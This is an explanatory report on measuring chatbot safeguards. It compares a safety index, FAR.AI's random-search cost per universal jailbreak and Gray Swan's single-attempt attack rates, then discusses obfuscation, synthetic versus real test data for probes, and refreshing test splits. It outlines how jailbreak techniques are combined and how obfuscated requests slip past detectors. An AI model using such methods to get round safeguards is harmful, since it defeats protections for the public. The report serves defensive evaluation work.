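In 2026, three organisations published scores for chatbots and their safeguards combined. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index of five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

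Two chatbots with different error rates can therefore get the same score. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a chatbot that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80%, and so would one that refused 75% and answered 90%. A reader who cares mainly about one kind of error needs both rates.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic for an attacker, who can download an open-weight model and run it without them. But the score doesn't show how safe the same model would be inside a company's service with a good guardrail.

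The nonprofit FAR.AI instead estimates how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per subject and dropped the attacks that worked on fewer than half. The remaining attacks had to pass a second round with 24 new requests per subject, and then work on at least 75% of 72 requests to count as universal. Because this threshold is high, occasional errors by the automatic grader can't make an attack count as universal.

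| Chatbot (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks from 500 attacks designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |

The $58 is an average for someone who has FAR.AI's tools and combines its techniques at random. An expert would need far fewer attempts. About one in 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal, compared with three in four of the expert's. The estimate also depends on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives $24 for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5. The technical report has a second estimate of $206 for the same chatbot and subject, which allows for near-identical jailbreaks and for the cost of confirming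 that one is reliable. Timm and colleagues report that the choice of method doesn't change the ranking.

The $14,200 is a statistical limit based on the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work is probably below 0.3%, so a random search would need more than 330 attacks on average. The limit is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't be used to rank them. It also assumes that the attacker uses only the techniques tested. Timm and colleagues report the result as a cost, but their test is still a fixed one because they deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the chatbot's replies.

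Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a third measure, the chance that an attack succeeds in a single attempt. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares the three measures.

| Measure | Meaning | What could change the number without any change to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index | Weighted average of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered | Different weights or a different mix of evaluations |
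| FAR.AI's cost | Average spending per universal jailbreak in a random search | The price of using the chatbot, or a different pool of techniques |
| Gray Swan's rate | Chance of a break within one attempt | A different choice of attacks |

Of the three, only the index takes account of harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would do perfectly on the other two.

### The case for fixed splits

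A fixed split gives every detector the same examples, which is hard to do with human attackers. Anthropic changed the questions and the way it paid participants between two of its red-teaming exercises, so differences in the results may not come from the classifiers. A fixed split is also cheap. FAR.AI's random search against Grok 4.5 cost $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks, or about $3,700 in total, while Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in its 2025 programme.

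Low-effort tests can also predict where stronger attacks will succeed. Timm and colleagues compared random and expert attacks across the five subjects for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten combinations of chatbot and subject ranked almost identically under both methods (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the expert used the same pool of techniques as the random attacks, so this doesn't show that a fixed test can predict the success of an attack that uses new techniques.

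Many attackers may never try anything new. The manipulated phishing pages that NIST describes used simple methods such as cropping and blurring. Known tricks can also keep working for a long time. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for one chatbot worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A tester ran this experiment, so it shows that attackers could reuse an old trick but doesn't measure how many do.

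Passing a test of known tricks is therefore worthwhile if the developer describes it as a minimum. Timm and colleagues treat their own standard this way. A system that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already block, but one that passes may still be insecure.

### Whether split results predict deployment

To predict a detector's recall in use, a provider also needs to know what share of harmful requests people obfuscate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of plain harmful requests and 50% of obfuscated ones. Overall recall is 89.2% if attackers obfuscate 2% of their requests, but 66% if they obfuscate 60%. The share may also rise after the provider introduces the detector, because people whose plain requests fail have a reason to obfuscate them.

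Providers can easily underestimate the share of harmful requests that are obfuscated if they look only at the requests they catch. Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful requests are obfuscated, and a detector catches 720 of the 800 plain requests and 100 of the 200 obfuscated ones. Obfuscated requests would make up about 12% of the harmful requests caught, but the true share is 20%. A better estimate requires people to label a random sample of all traffic, including requests the detector let through. Because harmful requests are rare, the sample may have to be large, or the provider may have to sample more heavily among requests that look encoded.

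The requests in the split also need to resemble real ones. Alfano and colleagues tested their cyberattack probe on conversations from an automated attacker, from actual use of AI systems, and from two data suppliers, Gray Swan and Handshake. They used a strict threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless validation conversations, and a loose one, meant to flag 5%.

| Source of test conversations | Harmful flagged, strict | Harmless flagged, strict | Harmful flagged, loose | Harmless flagged, loose |
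|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Actual use | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the strict threshold, a test with only synthetic conversations would have overestimated recall in actual use by 19 points and underestimated false positives. At the loose threshold, the gap in recall was only 5 points. How well a synthetic test predicts real performance can therefore depend on the threshold.

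The researchers then looked at which differences between synthetic and real data matter. In some synthetic conversations, a language model made up the output of the software tools the AI agent called, while in others the tools really ran. The researchers scored probes with a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled to match ordinary AUC. On conversations with real tools, a probe trained on made-up tool output scored 0.892, and one trained on real tool output scored 0.903. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero. When the test requests were adversarial, training on direct requests instead of adversarial ones also made little difference (0.910 compared with 0.917).

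The source of the conversations mattered much more. The next table uses the same score for probes trained on roughly equal amounts of data.

| Training data | New synthetic conversations | Conversations from actual use and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed sources | 0.930 | 0.836 |

A developer who had only synthetic test data would have preferred the probe trained on synthetic data alone, even though it performs much worse than the other probe on the other conversations. One language-model workflow labelled all the data, so its consistent errors could affect every score. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of obfuscation. Still, it is a good reason to build an adversarial split by manipulating real requests, where privacy rules allow, instead of requests invented by a language model.

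Results also become less useful over time. Once a split is public, developers can train on it or block its exact wording. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely shared jailbreaks, so they usually kept a technique's basic idea and rewrote the text. An evaluator can measure the effect by testing both the public wording and a new wording of the same technique. If the detector catches 95% of examples with the public wording but 60% with the new wording, much of its apparent robustness comes from recognising the text. Gray Swan reduces this problem by keeping its test items private, but then outsiders can't check the labels.

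### When to refresh a split

Evaluators should replace or extend a split when one of these things happens:

- Its examples turn up in a detector's training data.
- Most detectors score so highly that their confidence intervals overlap.
- Attackers start using an obfuscation that the split lacks.
- The protected chatbot learns to read an encoding that it couldn't read before.

Timm and colleagues recommend turning jailbreaks that red teamers discover into reusable templates for later tests. These templates are valuable because the jailbreaks worked against a real system, but they are biased against that system. Evaluators should keep that system's score on them separate from the main comparison until they have added attacks found against other systems.

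A new split is usually harder than the old one, so a change in score may come from the test rather than the detector. Running both the old and the new detector on both splits, at the same false positive rate, separates the two effects.

| Detector | Recall on old split | Recall on new split |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 60% |
| New | 88% | 75% |

The new detector has higher recall than the old one on both splits, by 3 points on the old split and 15 on the new one. But if the evaluator had tested each detector only on the split current at the time, recall would have appeared to fall from 85% to 75%. No single correction can convert old scores into new ones, because changing the split lowered the old detector's recall by 25 points and the new detector's by 13. Evaluators therefore need to keep working copies of old detectors, or retest them while their providers still offer them. They should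 also publish the split version with each score.

An evaluator should change the requests and the obfuscations separately. Changing only the requests shows whether detectors had overfit to the old ones. To test whether detectors can handle new obfuscations, the evaluator should apply them to the old requests.

An evaluator can also prepare for the next refresh of the test set by randomly splitting the new requests into two halves and publishing only one. At first, detectors should score about the same on both. If later detectors do clearly better on the published half, their developers have probably trained or tuned on it, and the private half gives the more reliable score.
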